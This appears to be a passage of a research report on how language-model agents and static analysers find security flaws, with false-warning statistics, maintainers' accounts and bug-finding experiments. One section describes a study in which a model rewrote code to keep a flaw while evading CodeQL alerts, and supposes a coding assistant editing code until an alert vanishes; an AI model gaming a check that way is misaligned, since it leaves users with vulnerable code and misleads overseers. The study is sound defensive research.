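A misjudged role means that the system treats a harmless piece of code as a source, a sink or another dangerous point. Misjudged roles account for 63% of false warnings, but the figure depends heavily on IRIS with GPT-4, which produced almost a third of those warnings. It also depends on the order of classification, because the researchers looked for misjudged roles first and didn't count a warning again if it also involved an overlooked sanitizer.

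A model inferred an impossible path in the text editor Vim, which has two functions with the same name, one for Windows and one for the operating system Haiku. No build contains both, but the model assumed that the first of two calls to the function would run the Haiku version and the second the Windows version. CodeQL made a different kind of mistake in the media project gpac, where 4,827 of its 6,345 warnings were about unchecked return values that the project's conventions guarantee to be safe.

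The effect of a stronger model on errors depends on whether the model makes the final judgement. In RepoAudit, where it does, moving from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to GPT-5.4 reduced false warnings from overlooked checks from 53 to 14, but those from misjudged roles rose from 226 to 296. In IRIS, where the model mostly labels methods and CodeQL follows the data, the share of errors from misjudged roles fell from 88% to 55%. Overlooked checks made up a larger share of the remaining errors, although their number fell.

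Li and colleagues present this as a general difference between the two designs, but the evidence for the first design is thin. Their other example of a model that judges is KNighter, in which a model writes rules for an analyser to apply. With KNighter, the share of misjudged roles stayed at 79%.

Missing knowledge about a project also explains many overlooked flaws. The researchers gave four systems a complete list of the functions that reserve and release memory in each project, and tested them again on 50 known memory leaks:

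| System | Leaks found without the list | Leaks found with the list |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 3 | 28 |
| RepoAudit, GPT-5.4 | 0 | 24 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 34 | 45 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 40 | 48 |

The agents had already inferred most of this information on their own. Even with the full list, CodeQL missed 22 leaks, so its tracing is also incomplete.

On the 24 current projects, Codex was by far the most reliable. Only 9 of its 44 warnings were false, compared with 103 of Claude Code's 131. Codex made 32 tool calls per warning and Claude Code made 21, which suggests that more checking before each report helps, although the two agents also use different models. Codex cost more per warning but less per real flaw, about $3.70 compared with $8.30 for Claude Code.

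A tool that gives few false warnings can still miss many flaws. In three Java projects, IRIS with GPT-5.4 reported 161 possible path traversals, 57 of them real according to the labels. Codex reported seven, of which five were real. Like Snyk's results, this suggests that an analyser is better at listing every place where the same problem occurs. IRIS had no such advantage on the other three flaw types, where all 107 of its warnings were false.

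### Analysers depend on how code is written too

An analyser ignores variable names, but its results can still depend on how code is worded. *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert*, from November 2026, tested this on 172 flows that CodeQL had correctly reported in real JavaScript packages. The researchers gave a language model each alert, but not CodeQL's rules, and had it rewrite one function as a programmer might during ordinary maintenance. The rewrite had to keep the flaw, and the researchers confirmed by hand that it did.

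After a model made three attempts per flow to remove the alert, CodeQL no longer reported 26% of the flows. When the same model tidied up the same functions without seeing the alerts, CodeQL still reported every flow. The 26% rate therefore applies to deliberate attempts to remove an alert, and ordinary editing may rarely have this effect.

All 70 successful rewrites exploited gaps in CodeQL's rules for library functions, and 64 of them involved functions for which CodeQL already had a rule. Other analysers had similar gaps. Of the rewrites that could be tested on three analysers, 53% escaped all three. IRIS presumably inherits many of these gaps because it relies on CodeQL to follow the data.

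This weakness is easier to repair than a language model's shortcut because the researchers traced every lost alert to one of seven gaps, whereas nobody can identify the rule that makes a neural network more likely to flag long functions. Until someone fills those gaps, a missing alert is weak evidence that code has been fixed, so a coding assistant that edits code until the alert disappears could leave it vulnerable.

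### Agents that find real flaws

In 2026, agents that search whole projects and run the code found so many flaws that their results are hard to reconcile with the poor scores of many earlier detectors. In February, Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in open-source libraries. A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws. According to CyberScoop, outside security firms or Anthropic reviewed 1,752 of those the model had rated high or critical. Over 90% were real, and over 62% deserved a high or critical rating.

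By 22 May, maintainers had patched only 97 of the 1,596 findings they had received, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. But they had acknowledged 1,451 of the findings, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed time to design patches. The low number of patches is therefore poor evidence that the findings were wrong. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described serious flaws that an unreleased model had found in software including Chrome, Safari and Linux.

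Anthropic has an interest in these results, but people who receive the reports describe the same change. One account is *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), by the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit that runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt. ISRG says that most AI-written reports that open-source projects received in 2025 were probably worthless, while those of 2026 usually point to a real bug. The 2026 reports are still often wrong about how severe a bug is or whether anyone can exploit it.

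Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in February 2026 after a flood of invented ones. By October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) described a large volume of high-quality reports. He considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding the security context, which determines whether a bug is a vulnerability.

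Two maintainers' accounts from November 2026 give more detail. In *Myths in R2Land*, pancake (2026) describes 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner about radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs. Each came with a reproducer, a file or script that triggers the problem. He tested them all and found no false alarms. The scanner had built and run radare2 and verified its findings before sending them.

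Results for the network monitor Zeek were more mixed. *90 Days Later* (Typanski, 2026) reports that the project team's first large scan, using OpenAI models, produced 146 findings. A good part were real, but some were unverified and others misread Zeek's security policy. The security company Trail of Bits then reported 37 issues with scripts to reproduce them, and Typanski calls these reports far better than the internal results.

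The internal scans had found only 12 of those 37 issues. Several AI-assisted scans repeatedly found some of the same flaws, but only one of them found certain others. It can therefore be almost certain that a reported flaw is real, even if the scan that found it missed many more.

### Finding bugs that cause no crash

Most automated bug-finding relies on an obvious failure, such as a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) examines bugs that cause no such failure but break a rule about what the program should do. For example, unpacking a compressed file should return exactly the original data.

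*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test in which researchers selected 21 known bugs from four software projects. The model received the faulty source code but not the repair. It had three runs per bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. A bug counted as found if any input made the faulty and repaired versions behave differently.

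The researchers compared four methods. In *code review*, an agent reads the code and looks for errors. In an *informal proof*, the model tries to argue step by step that the code is correct and looks for where the argument fails. *Fuzzing* runs the program on many generated inputs. *Symbolic execution* represents inputs as unknowns and calculates which values lead to each execution path. The table shows how many bugs Claude Mythos 5 found.

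| Method | Model had to infer the rule | Researchers supplied the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with a model's help | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution directed by a model | 0 | 2 |

The researchers assumed that a successful input meant the model had reasoned correctly about the broken rule. Trying up to 3,000 inputs per bug was probably not enough to succeed by luck, since fuzzing found nothing when the model had to infer the rule. The inputs were also scored only after each run, so the model could not use the scores to improve its guesses.

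These results are good evidence that Mythos 5 can work out a lot about what code does by reading it. Supplying the rule almost doubled the number of bugs that code review found, so the model often had trouble identifying what the program was supposed to do. The models in Sun and Meng's tests had similar difficulty with missing permission checks.

Handing work to a tool did not always help. In the symbolic-execution test with the rule supplied, the model identified 13 bugs while reading the source code, but the tool confirmed only two.

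Newer models also did much better. With code review and no supplied rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 1 bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found 5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. These bugs were public, so the models may have remembered some of them. In a separate round, the researchers also found previously undisclosed bugs in macOS, the Linux kernel and the Rust compiler, which memory cannot explain.

### What a working reproduction proves

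If a reproducer sends a visitor's text into a database query and retrieves every user's record, running it confirms that the data flows from the visitor to the query. But the agent may have chosen that piece of code for reasons other than having traced the flow itself.

Anthropic describes several ways Opus 4.6 found bugs. The model looked at past fixes to find similar bugs that remained, spotted patterns that often cause problems, or understood a piece of logic well enough to know which input would break it. Only the last clearly requires following the program. In another project, Anthropic had an agent infer expected properties of code from function names, comments and documentation, and write tests for them. A misleading name might lead the agent to write a useless test, but a failing test can expose the mistake.

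The absence of false alarms in the radare2 reports is very useful to the maintainer, but it doesn't show how accurate the model was before testing. Suppose one agent suspects 200 places in a project, of which 10 are flawed, and another suspects 10 places, of which 9 are flawed. If each reproduces 8 flaws and reports only those, both reports will contain 8 real flaws and no false alarms, although 5% of the first agent's suspicions were correct and 90% of the second's.

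Failing to reproduce a vulnerability doesn't show that the code is safe, either. NodeMedic-FINE failed to demonstrate the flaw in almost half of the exploitable packages. A reproducer can also demonstrate intended behaviour, such as `execaCommand` running a system command. Someone still has to decide whether the behaviour breaks the project's security rules, and that judgement was wrong in Zeek's internal scans and many of the reports to curl.

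Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the bottleneck is now assessing which possible issues are real, rather than finding them. He estimates that a model's raw output contains about as much noise as the inbox where outsiders send their reports.

Researchers could check whether an agent traces data before testing by having it record the source, the sink and the steps between them before it runs anything, and comparing this record with the execution. They could also give it repaired versions of the same projects and count the suspected vulnerabilities as well as the final reports. Li and colleagues' study of 24 projects comes closest to measuring false alarms on ordinary code, but it used older models than the maintainers' scans did.

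Surface cues still influence where an agent looks even when it runs the code. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent whose task was to produce an input that would crash the program, and confusing names made it fail far more often.
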